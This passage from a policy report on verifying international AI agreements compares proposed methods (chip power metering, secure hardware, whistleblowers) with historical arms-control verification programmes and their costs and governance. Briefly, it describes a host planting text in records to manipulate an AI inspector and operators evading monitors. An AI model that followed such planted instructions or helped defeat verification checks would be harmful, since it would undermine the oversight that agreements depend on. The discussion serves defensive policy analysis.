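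But a foreign government would have to trust the chip. China and the United States might each worry that a chip made by the other contained a back door. The partners in the Trilateral Initiative never settled how to authenticate their plutonium detector, and an AI chip is far more complicated. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning chips and checking their layout against the design files, but how to do this is still a research problem. Operators might also have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

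### AI inspectors and human witnesses

Another proposal is to use an AI system as an inspector. Both sides would first have to trust it. It would read the host's secret records, report only whether the host had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. This would extend information barriers to questions that no fixed measurement could answer. The host could try to manipulate the system by planting text in the records, and IFP expects a constant contest between such attacks and the defences against them.

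Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them the easiest to introduce. A secret training run would need engineers, and any of them might report it. Whether one does depends on how many people know and how loyal or frightened they are. A whistleblower in a state that suppresses dissent would also need protection from the government that broke the agreement.

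### How ready the methods are

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, judged which kinds of agreement states could verify at the time and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
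| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row covers most of the limits on training that governments might negotiate. One way to verify these limits would be to install special hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results confidentially. Harack and colleagues made their forecast under deliberately difficult assumptions, for example that developers could train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But the "yes" depends on someone paying for and installing the hardware.

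Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, thought that operators could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until research had progressed substantially, but that the methods based on people could give some assurance sooner. The two assessments are compatible but not fully independent, since Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist, worked on both.

The 2026 trials have since given power metering some experimental support, but they are still closer to the first laboratory measurements of a warhead than to daily reporting from a monitoring station.

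### What companies would buy anyway

Several parts of an inspection system already have commercial buyers. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used a current probe and digital recorder from ordinary manufacturers. Data centre operators buy power meters and network taps to run their sites. Cloud customers want Confidential Computing because it protects their data.

Customers might also pay for spot checks. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* lets customers of a proprietary AI service check that the provider did the training or inference they paid for. For example, a bank that had paid to adapt a model to its records could check that the provider had not skipped some of the work.

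Ordinary customers can switch providers or sue, so none of these buyers needs a power probe that both the US and Chinese governments trust, or a sealed cabinet that would reveal tampering by a foreign intelligence service. IFP considers most verification technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop on its own.

Legislation could create some demand for verification technology. IFP supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require AI chips to support location checks, to prevent smuggling. Manufacturers would have to develop some of the secure hardware that inspectors could use. But the checks would show only where a chip was, and inspectors would also need to know what it was computing.

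### Who pays now

IFP reports that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. At a hypothetical $250,000 per person, employing them all would cost $12.5 million a year, excluding equipment.

Much of the visible work comes from small organisations. Pivotal Research, which funds AI safety research, supported the trial by Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and with MATS, a research training programme. Both trials used a GPU from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, so the best evidence for power metering depends partly on equipment from a company with an interest in the field.

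Amodo is also developing its own pilot system, which uses network taps and re-runs work on a rack of H200 GPUs, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The same post describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of servers containing Nvidia's H100 chips. Amodo says this team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. These are the companies' own claims, and the post gives no measurements from either project.

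Letting the attackers control the test plan is sensible. Lucid's tests could supply what the British–Norwegian warhead exercises lacked, if the team publishes detection rates as well as a list of faults.

Funding for AI safety does not necessarily support verification. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, the computing is for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Verification researchers could use the same kind of computers, but Nvidia made this pledge for a different purpose.

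### What AI Forge covers

AI Forge is a research programme run by DARPA (formerly ARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. NSF says the programme will bring universities, companies and government together to fund university-led projects through a forum planned for summer 2026.

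DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for researchers, sets out 15 challenges in three areas: understanding how AI systems reach decisions, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack. None is about checking how another state uses chips or whether it complies with an agreement.

The guide often uses "verifiable", but usually to describe evidence that helps an operator trust its own AI system. One challenge is closer to AI verification because it calls for a reliable record of an AI system's history from training to deployment, including which parts other AI systems wrote. Methods for creating such a record could help inspectors, since an honest declaration would contain some of the same information. But the record is meant to show American agencies what software they are running, and the programme does not cover how to detect whether a foreign government has falsified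 such a record.

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that industry neglects these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. The same argument applies to AI verification. The agencies plan to update the challenges every six months, so they could add verification without starting a new programme.

### The employees' letter and IFP's proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves, which could speed up progress and leave people with less control over it.

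In proposals published in August, IFP examined the letter's claims. It found evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but was much less certain how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended preparing, partly because a government that waited for a crisis might have only crude options. IFP argued that without better verification, governments that wanted a reliable agreement might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better tools could let them restrict the most dangerous research while leaving other uses alone.

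IFP made 23 recommendations, including these on verification:

- CAISI and industry should jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium to set goals, award grants and coordinate the other projects.
- The consortium should organise shared hardware testbeds. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal prototype cluster tens of millions.
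- Philanthropists should fund prizes for solving specific problems, such as identifying a chip's work from its power use when the operator is trying to hide it.
- The consortium should coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work others could fully verify.
- DARPA should fund complete prototypes, with ARPA's Project Vela as the precedent, and the NSF should fund the underlying science.

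These sums and the ones below are nominal. IFP gives no price for the verifiable data centre, but it cites a RAND estimate that a facility designed to prevent the theft of model weights would cost $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million at commercial scale. These figures are only a rough indication, because a verifiable data centre would need different equipment, some of which could create new openings for spies.

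The $84 million a year that IFP proposes for CAISI would pay for the whole organisation, with a staff of 184. The staff would mainly evaluate AI models and advise the government, and IFP does not say how much of the budget would go to verification.

The most useful proposal may be a larger competition, which IFP calls an adversarial grand challenge. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements with the others, such as to run only inference. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The results would show how often cheating succeeded, although IFP accepts that competitors would be weaker opponents than a national intelligence agency. Lucid and others are already developing the idea, so they could benefit if the government adopted it.

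IFP is less convincing on how to win foreign trust. It acknowledges that other governments might distrust technology developed with the US government, and that joint development would ideally be better, but considers speed more important. However, China would also have to accept the devices, so it would at least need to examine the designs early enough to influence them.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

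The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

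In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) carried his remarks, which also covered prompt warnings of serious incidents but did not mention verification.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a notification system rather than broad rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

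IFP wants the dialogue to also cover which verification technologies the two countries might use and whether they or a third party would carry out the checks. Such talks would give engineers some idea of what a future inspector would need to measure and what the host would allow, without committing either government to a limit on AI.

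## What the record implies for the cost, timing and organisation of AI verification

If the talks between Washington and Beijing turn to verification, both governments will want to know what the equipment would cost and how soon engineers could have it ready. The seven arms control programmes give a rough guide. Their costs and timelines vary widely, partly because only some were developing equipment for an existing treaty.

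### The seven programmes compared

| Programme | First funding | First working prototype | First treaty use | Highest known yearly spending, 2025 dollars | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic research (Vela Uniform) | 1959 | 1961 | After 1974, to estimate the yields of Soviet tests | $257 million | ARPA |
| Nuclear detection satellites (Vela) | 1959 | 1963 | 1963 | $106 million | ARPA and the Air Force |
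| Missile inspection equipment | 1983 | 1987 | 1988 | $253 million | Pentagon and Sandia |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976 | 1984 | None, but its methods passed to the IMS | $41 million | Conference on Disarmament |
| International Monitoring System | 1997 | 1995, inherited from the experts' third test | Provisional only | $139 million | CTBTO |
| Xenon detectors | Mid-1990s | 1999 | Provisional only | $7 million | Four government laboratories |
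| Warhead authentication | 1967 | 1999 | None | $7 million | Weapons laboratories |

The conversions use the US consumer price index, which was about 322 in 2025. It was 38.8 in 1970, so ARPA's $31 million for seismic research that year becomes 31 × 322 ÷ 38.8 = $257 million. The IMS figure is already in 2025 money. The others convert as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Spending | Year | Money of the day | Price index | Multiplier | 2025 dollars |
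|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic research | 1970 | 31.0 | 38.8 | 8.30 | 257 |
| Satellite sensors | 1990 | 43.2 | 130.7 | 2.46 | 106 |
| Inspection technology | 1991 | 107.0 | 136.2 | 2.36 | 253 |
| Data centre systems | 1997 | 20.3 | 160.5 | 2.01 | 41 |
| Radioactivity research | 1997 | 3.4 | 160.5 | 2.01 | 7 |
| University consortium | 2014 | 5.0 | 236.7 | 1.36 | 7 |

Differences in scope affect these comparisons more than inflation does. The National Research Council gives annual seismic budgets only from 1970. If the $66 million rate reported for 1961 is right, the wider Vela Uniform programme cost over $700 million a year at its height. The satellite figure covers only the Energy Department's sensors. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the inspection figure, which is the Defense Nuclear Agency's budget for several treaties. The $41 million is American spending on the data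 centre after the experts had finished their work. Both $7 million figures leave out most of what governments spent, and the university grant also funded work on other subjects.

The table omits CORONA because its funders wanted it for intelligence rather than verification. It cost roughly $600 million a year in 2025 dollars, far more than most entries in the table.

Five of the programmes had a working prototype two to eight years after their first funding. The Vela satellites and the missile inspection equipment then went into treaty use within about a year, because governments had already reached an agreement or were close to one. Most of the long delays in the table came from politics. Warhead authentication is the exception, because engineers were still finding faults in the machines three decades after the first trial.

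### Three reference points for cost

| Reference point | Cost in 2025 dollars | Nearest sum proposed for AI | Likely error if applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device built in a rush (CargoScan) | $99 million | Tens of millions for a test cluster | A factor of three either way |
| A sustained national research programme (Vela seismology) | $76–200 million a year | At least $84 million a year for all of CAISI | A factor of three either way |
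| A standing international network (IMS) | $139 million a year | None | A factor of ten |

The errors are judgements, based on the calculations below.

CargoScan, the X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile plant, cost about $40 million at 1990 prices, including its development, or about $99 million in 2025 dollars (40 × 322 ÷ 130.7). It was in place a little over three years after the government asked Sandia for a demonstration of gate monitoring. The neutron detector that Sandia finished in 12 months has no published price. Even if it had used the Energy Department's entire 1990 budget for radiation detection, it would have cost $32 million in 2025 dollars, and it probably cost much less.

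A power monitor made from commercial probes might cost less to develop than CargoScan, while a network recorder that two rival governments could both trust might cost more. Some software problems could cost much less to solve. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, with average speed gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times. However, the prize money understates the cost of the research because it does not cover the losing teams' work.

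American spending on seismology is the best evidence of what a sustained programme costs. The United States spent $202 million before 1970. Prices in the mid-1960s were about a tenth of today's, so that is about $2.1 billion in 2025 dollars, or roughly $200 million a year. ARPA's budgets from 1970 to 1987, converted year by year, add another $1.36 billion, or $76 million a year.

Employing the roughly 50 people now working on technical AI verification might cost $12.5 million a year, so even the lower average would mean a sixfold increase. Some of the money could come from X-Labs, a National Science Foundation initiative for research organisations that tackle problems universities and companies cannot easily solve. According to IFP, the foundation has allocated $1.5 billion to it over ten years. A tenth of that would be $15 million a year, enough to more than double the field.

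The IMS is harder to apply to AI. Suppose inspectors had to monitor 200 large data centres, each with equipment costing as much as an average IMS station. That average is about $2.7 million in 2025 dollars, so the equipment would cost $540 million. Running an IMS station, with its share of the data centre and other verification work, costs about $0.29 million a year, or $58 million for 200 sites. The yearly total then depends on how long the equipment lasts:

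- 20 years: 540 ÷ 20 + 58 = $85 million
- 5 years: 540 ÷ 5 + 58 = $166 million

Re-running the operators' work would cost far more. If each site had 10,000 chips and inspectors re-ran 5% of the work, they would need 500 chips per site. At 72 chips and $3 million per rack, each site would need seven racks, costing $21 million. Spread over five years, the chips alone for 200 sites would cost $840 million a year. Re-running 1% would cut this cost by about four-fifths but catch fewer violations. Nobody can estimate the cost to better than about a factor of ten without knowing which methods an agreement would use.

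Baker is more confident about the cost of inspecting chips in data centres. His rough calculations suggest that this cost, including interruptions to facilities, would be no higher than what states already accept for checking civil nuclear material. Adding verification features to the chips would cost extra, and Baker expects it will take more research to keep that cost acceptable.

### What Vela did for the 1963 treaty

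IFP wants DARPA to fund AI verification prototypes and cites Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban, which is a common simplification. The Vela satellites monitored the treaty, but Vela Uniform studied underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. ARPA had started both in 1959, when governments were still negotiating a complete ban. DARPA's web page, *VELA*, dates the first satellite launch to three days after the signing, but governments signed the treaty in August 1963 and the launch was in October.

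Sproull (2006), in *Dr. Robert Sproull*, an interview about his time as ARPA's director from 1963 to 1965, called Vela Uniform's work "at that time irrelevant", though very important later. He thought neither government had wanted to ban underground tests, so the argument over the number of inspections had not mattered either. He was speaking more than forty years after the events, but his account is consistent with the treaty, which did not ban underground tests.

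ARPA's research also helped the treaty by giving military leaders technical grounds to support it when they might otherwise have opposed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted assurance that the United States could detect violations, so Sproull's first task was to help them prepare their testimony to Congress.

The Vela satellites show that a government can go from first funding to treaty monitoring in about four years. Vela Uniform shows only that research may become useful much later if the funder has another reason to keep paying, which in that case was intelligence on Soviet tests. Intelligence agencies also want to know what foreign data centres are doing, which gives them a reason to pay for satellites and spies, but much less reason to pay for a verification device designed to hide most of what it measures.

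### Explosions stay the same and chips do not

A one-kiloton explosion releases the same energy now as it did in 1958, so a seismic record from the 1960s can still help calibrate a modern station. AI has no such fixed unit. Negotiators might limit the computing used to train a single model, but Daley points out that better algorithms would let developers stay below the limit and still produce the capability it was meant to prevent.

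IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a limit on training compute would have to fall by a factor of 100 in two years to keep stopping the same capability, or by a factor of nine if efficiency improved threefold a year. Developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run, by giving it more computing power when it answers. Daley therefore treats a large training run as a warning sign that inspectors can observe for now, and expects what they monitor to change.

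The instruments would also become outdated as chips change. A power monitor has to be trained on recordings of permitted work on a particular chip, and a new chip may need new recordings. An AI monitor that took as long as Xenon International did to get from field test to delivery could arrive after data centres had replaced the chips it was designed for. This problem affects simple external sensors less than features built into one model of chip.

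Another difference is that companies own most of the equipment. Privately owned sites can still be inspected. Soviet monitors spent years outside a rocket-motor factory in Utah, and the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to commercial plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the convention allows inspectors to start a challenge inspection within 12 hours of notification, and that the inspected state cannot refuse it. But the paper also reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information.

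Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain the difference. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide, but like a fermenter it has many uses, because the same chips can run commercial services, scientific research and military programmes.

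Commercial parts should make AI verification cheaper than most of the historical programmes, but governments would still have to pay for tamper protection, joint examination and hostile testing.

AI could also speed up the research. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days each, the company's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. Anthropic was testing its own models on a single problem, but similar help could produce better software for classifying power readings or checking cryptographic proofs.

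AI would do less to speed up the slow steps that follow. Xenon International took eight years to go from its first performance tests in May 2016 to its first commercial delivery in May 2024. Engineering for production took about 14 months of that. If AI had halved this step, the eight years would have shrunk by only about 7%. Field trials take a fixed time, and a foreign government may want months to examine the hardware. AI could also help an operator find new ways to cheat.

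### Baker's cautious optimism

Baker concludes that, if governments and companies prepare, the main obstacles to verifying AI agreements (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent) will be no more serious than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. For example, an AI agreement might require states to disclose where their data centres are, which is no more sensitive than what the United States and the Soviet Union told each other about where they kept nuclear weapons.

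Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and that all grew out of weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete AI system whose legal powers and methods can expand quickly when governments want more.

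The record of success is less reassuring than it sounds, because there were only a few known attempts at serious violations and an undetected violation would not appear in the count. Baker also compares AI mainly with systems that states adopted. He leaves out methods that were never adopted, such as the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium detector, although AI verification could fail in the same way. His argument establishes that the obstacles have precedents, but not how likely states are to overcome them.

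Baker wrote in 2023 that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority. He thought this could change as the risks became more pressing. *Trust but Quantify*, a study of 31 arms control agreements by Wan, Miars and colleagues, suggests that danger alone may not be enough to make states accept much more demanding verification. The study scored each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, based on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones.

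START I scored 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8, even though biological weapons can be extremely dangerous. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had similar reasons and abilities to demand inspections. That would favour a deal between the United States and China over a worldwide one. But the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.8 despite being far from symmetrical, since Iran accepted inspections in return for sanctions relief. A state may therefore accept intrusive checks if the other side offers enough. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what an agreement provides for rather than how often it detects cheating.

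### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computing. To check compliance, inspectors might want records of chip use and network traffic. Even if each record seemed harmless, a rival could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI.

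Daley argues that this fear of spying reinforces itself. The inspected state restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear. An improved monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The 1967 American warhead trial supports part of this argument, because X-ray images exposed many more secrets but barely improved the inspectors' judgements. CargoScan is evidence against it, since inspectors eventually used the system despite Soviet worries about its images. The loop is a real danger, but negotiators have sometimes stopped it by agreeing on exactly what a device may record.

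Daley's main remedy is a property he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Some AI devices could do this in the same way as information barriers for warheads, but Daley thinks it is unproven that a whole AI verification system could do so against a hostile state. He also wants independent teams to test claims about evasion, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection each time an agreement is close.

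Daley says AI cannot wait two decades for joint experiments like those of the Group of Scientific Experts, and recommends short cycles of testing instead. The group's history suggests that short cycles are possible. After treaty negotiations began in 1994, the group took only about five months to move its third test from a plan to full-scale operation. That test relied on many years of earlier work, so an AI group could not expect to match its speed at first, but it could begin with a modest joint trial, such as measuring the same chip in two countries and comparing the results.

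### The case against paying early

Daley also gives a reason not to rely too much on early research. Verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI has little reason to warn its rivals of its progress. The Cold War treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and there may be no such balance in AI. If governments never want an agreement, no inspectors will use the devices that the research produced.

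Early work may also solve the wrong problem, as some laboratory studies for the missile treaties reportedly did. The fast turnover of AI chips makes this more likely. Public money could displace private money. IFP itself says that the National Science Foundation should not spend its limited funds on verification if a new wave of American philanthropy pays for it.

These objections apply most strongly to buying equipment for hundreds of sites before anyone has agreed what to measure, and less strongly to a small research programme. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States often entered negotiations without long preparation, and warned that waiting for complete plans would mean missing the chance of an agreement. It also thought that new monitoring methods could lead governments to consider limits they had dismissed as unverifiable. A few tens of millions of dollars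 a year would keep people and test equipment available, and governments could postpone the larger spending decision until they know whether they want an agreement.

### Which institution should run it

| Institution | What it did well | What it would lack for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence research agency (ARPA) | Brought separate teams together and paid for large instruments | The trust of rival governments, and a role in running the finished equipment |
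| Weapons laboratories | Built a neutron detector in a year with staff they already employed | The AI companies' knowledge of their own systems |
| International expert group | Persuaded rival states to test shared methods before a treaty | Speed, and experience with company secrets |
| Treaty secretariat (CTBTO) | Kept a worldwide network running on regular contributions | An agreement to give it members, money and access |
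| Public-private consortium | Not used in any of the seven programmes | A track record, and independence from the companies under inspection |

ARPA was good at starting projects, and Sproull thought one of its great strengths was bringing together teams that did not normally work with each other. But he thought getting a new technology into use was harder than developing it. ARPA therefore tried to place its contracts through the armed services, which would be the eventual users. AI verification has no such user yet, so a DARPA programme could produce a good prototype and have nobody to give it to.

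The weapons laboratories had steady funding, experienced staff and a culture of careful testing. Sandia Lab News reported that the first Vela satellites never needed their backup systems in the six months after launch. Much of the equivalent expertise for AI is in the companies that design chips and train models. These companies would have a conflict of interest similar to that of the laboratories, which worked on arms control while making warheads. A company should help inspectors understand its chips, but it should not decide whether the monitor on them is good enough.

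An expert group could start work before any agreement is reached. IFP suggests that the existing network of national AI institutes work with similar bodies in other countries, including China. This would provide some of the foreign participation that an American programme cannot provide alone. AI researchers would be handling company secrets, however, whereas the seismologists in Geneva could share most of their data. The researchers could start with publicly available models and ordinary chips, which would let both sides publish the results.

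A secretariat becomes useful once there is something to administer, but some work can begin before one exists. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools with possible AI versions. It rates the feasibility of a complete inventory of data-centre hardware as low, because no central body has the power to demand one. But researchers could build a public database of news reports, scientific papers, patents and chip shipments without anyone's permission. The agency's own database of this kind updates twice a day, and individual analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day maintaining it. An AI version would help a future inspectorate decide where to look, though it would not verify an agreement.

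Even a well-designed secretariat depends on its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot impose penalties itself. New START's joint commission, a smaller body run by two governments, decided by consensus, so it could do little when Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

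The proposed consortium is the only model in the table that would include the AI companies from the start. IFP argues that the government should take part because it can secure the companies' cooperation and knows what an international agreement would need to verify. A consortium with money to award could also avoid the problem the United States had in 1990, when several agencies paid for research and nobody was in charge. To be credible, it would need outside testers with the right to publish failures, and rules to stop companies from blocking methods they find inconvenient.

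No institution in the table could do the whole job alone. A consortium could build prototypes and run test sites while an expert group from several countries tried the same methods independently. If governments reached an agreement, a secretariat could take over equipment that its members had already examined. The transfer would need planning from the start, with future inspectors involved in the tests and a budget for replacing instruments as chips change.
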